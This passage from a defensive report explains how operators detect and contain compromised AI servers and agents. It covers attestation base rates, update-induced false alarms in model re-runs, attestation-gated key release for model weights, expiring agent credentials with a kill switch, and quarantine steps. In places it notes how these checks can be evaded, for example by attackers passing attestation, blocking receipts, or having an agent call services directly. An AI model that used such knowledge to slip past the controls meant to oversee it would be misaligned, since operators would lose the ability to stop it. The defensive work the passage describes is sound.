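If the attacker knows how to pass the check, all 100 compromised machines pass along with the 97,902 sound ones. The risk that a machine that passes is compromised is then 100 in 98,002, or about 0.1%, so a pass gives the operator almost no information. An attacker in the kernel may be able to pass a check that relies on the endpoint's own measurements. An attacker who copies prompts but never changes an answer would also pass every re-run.

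A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If such a check has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first, failing it as well would raise the chance of compromise from 4% to about 67%. Repeating the same check on the same software might only produce the same false alarm.

A missing report can also be evidence of compromise. Suppose 100 of 100,000 machines are compromised and attackers block half of their reports, while crashes and network faults stop 1% of sound machines from reporting in a given hour. Then 50 compromised machines and 999 sound ones would be silent, so a silent machine would have about a 5% chance of being compromised. It would deserve much the same response as a machine that failed attestation.

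A gap in an agent's receipt log is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been idle. *Notarized Agents* suggests having selected services issue receipts at regular intervals, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap would then be a sign that someone was blocking receipts, but the protocol doesn't yet include regular receipts.

### Why routine updates cause false alarms

A routine update can cause false alarms if the verifier still expects the old software. Suppose an operator installs a new kernel on 50 of 1,000 servers before the verifier receives the new reference value. All 50 fail attestation, and if another server fails at the same time because it is compromised, the operator has to find it among 51 alarms.

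Updates can also affect the results of re-running a model, even if its weights stay the same. Cankaya found that major updates to the libraries that perform a GPU's calculations changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Minor firmware differences had no effect, and neither did one small library update on the GPU tested. An auditor needs the same library version as the server if they require an exact match. If they allow a tolerance, they may have to measure again how much honest runs differ.

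Someone has to decide how much variation in the results is acceptable. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to different inference software changed the results about as much as reducing the precision of the model's stored intermediate values. They left that software out of their main set of honest runs. Including it would have made real reductions in precision harder to detect.

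If false alarms follow every update, staff may start approving new measurements without checking them, and an attacker who makes changes the same day may go unnoticed. Operators can avoid many of these alarms by computing the new reference values on a separate machine before the update, then installing the update on a few servers before the rest.

### Releasing keys only after a check

An operator can limit the damage from a compromise by giving each machine as few secrets as possible. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how a developer could license a model to a customer without handing over a readable copy:

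1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer.
2. The developer gives the decryption key to a key broker, along with a policy that identifies the approved software.
3. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine and sends the broker an attestation report.
4. The broker releases the key only if the report satisfies the policy.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

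A server with the wrong software gets only encrypted weights. Confidential AI, which sells this kind of service, had to add an identity for each workload because the launch report alone was not specific enough. Each of its virtual machines runs several containers that start after the launch measurement, so they all share the same report, and any container could have requested another's key.

A forged report would defeat this check, and the broker can't take back a key that it has already released.

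### Short-lived credentials and a kill switch

Credentials for outside services are easier to withdraw than a decryption key. In the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe, an agent's credentials expire within minutes, and an operator revokes them by not issuing new ones. A copied credential soon stops working, but an attacker who stays on the server can keep obtaining new credentials until a check fails.

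Their system also checks a kill switch before every action that the agent submits for approval, so the operator can stop those actions without waiting for a credential to expire. This works only if the services refuse unapproved requests, since a compromised agent could otherwise call them directly.

These controls make the agent depend on more machines. If the approval service goes down, every agent has to stop, because allowing actions without approval would give an attacker a reason to disable the service. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this drawback and the delay that approval adds to each action. They haven't measured how well their system works across real deployments.

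### Quarantine and rebuilding

An operator should respond differently to different alarms. In the example above, shutting down all 2,088 failing machines would interrupt 1,998 sound ones. A reasonable first response is to withhold new keys and run a different check. Servers that store no data are easy to replace, so the operator could rebuild them after one failure. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could use automatic shutdowns to disable the whole service, so the operator also needs to limit how many machines the system can shut down without a person's approval.

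If the second check also fails, the operator can proceed as follows:

1. Block the server's connections at the network switch or cloud firewall. An attacker could make the server ignore a command to disconnect itself.
2. Revoke its credentials with the services that issued them, and tell the key broker to refuse its requests.
3. Save the outside logs and, if possible, copies of the server's disk and memory. Restarting the server first would destroy evidence in memory.
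4. Build a replacement from files the attacker couldn't change, and fix the security hole before connecting it to the network.
5. Check the replacement, then issue it new keys and credentials.
6. Re-run every output from the suspected period, not just a sample.

The last step can identify which users received altered answers. In the earlier example, re-running all 10,000 outputs would find all 100 alterations if each was visible, and the company could then contact the affected users. Re-running the outputs would not show whether the attacker had also copied those users' prompts.
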